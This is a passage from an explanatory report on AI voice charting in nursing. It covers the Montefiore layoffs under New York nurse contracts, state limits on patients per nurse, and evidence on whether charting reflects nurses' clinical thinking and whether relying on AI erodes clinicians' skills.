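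The Montefiore layoffs tested the New York safeguards within months. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), a union official called them a violation of the new contract. A city council member urged Montefiore to honour the contract by holding "meaningful discussion" of its AI plans, which suggests the clause gives nurses a right to talks rather than a veto. The layoffs went ahead. World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) concluded that the contract offered no meaningful protection. The site is hostile to the union's leadership, but the loss of these 12 jobs gives its conclusion some support.

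For a nurse worried about extra patients, the staffing clause in the New York contracts probably matters more than the AI clause. The contracts set enforceable limits on patients per nurse, according to AJMC's *Historic NYC Nursing Strike Ends With 3-Year Contract Wins* (2026). A hospital already at the limit cannot assign a nurse another patient, even if software saves time.

State law can do the same. California limits nurses on general medical and surgical wards to five patients each, and Oregon passed its own limits in 2023. Most states have no such limits. Laws specifically about AI in nursing are newer and narrower. Oregon, for example, has banned labeling software as a nurse, but that doesn't affect a tool that fills in a nurse's flowsheet. No state law appears to specifically regulate voice charting by nurses.

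### Charting as part of a nurse's thinking

Some nurses object that charting is more than clerical work. A nurse choosing between "moderate" and "weak" for a patient's grip has to judge how strong it felt, and may notice that it was "strong" that morning. If software does the charting, the nurse may think less about the patient.

There is good evidence that charting reflects nurses' thinking. Sarah Rossetti helped develop CONCERN, an early warning system that looks for signs of worry in how nurses chart, such as checking vital signs more often than required or adding comments. In a randomised trial published in 2025, covering more than 60,000 hospital stays, patients on wards with the system had a 35.6% lower risk of death. Rossetti is a named inventor on a related patent application. The trial doesn't show that typing causes the thinking, since a worried nurse could leave the same signs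 by voice. But if voice made extra entries almost effortless, nurses might add them without being worried, and a system like CONCERN would need recalibrating.

Evidence that clinicians lose skills when they rely on AI comes from work other than nursing. In a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland, doctors who had become used to AI assistance found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations without it, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study was observational, and spotting a growth is quite different from recording a pulse. In a survey reported by HIT Consultant, 53% of nurses feared that overreliance on generative AI could erode clinical decision-making.

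However, much charting involves little thought. Nurses at NYU Langone complained of recording the same skin condition in several places, and the repeat entries add nothing to their understanding of the patient. Goettl contrasts "click-boxing" with telling the patient's story, and thinks listening software in doctors' offices has brought back some of the story. No experiment appears to have compared how well nurses reason about patients when dictating and when typing.

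The objection applies more to some of Oracle's functions than to others. Dictation leaves the judgement with the nurse, who has to decide that a patient's grip is weak before saying so. But the flowsheet also serves as a checklist, and a nurse who dictates from memory, without seeing the empty rows, may forget to examine the patient's heels. The agent could display the unfilled rows after each dictation. Summaries are the greater risk because the agent selects and connects information, which a nurse would otherwise do while reading the chart. An experienced nurse can probably skip some of that work safely. A new nurse still has to learn it, and could write a short summary of one patient each shift before opening the agent's summary.
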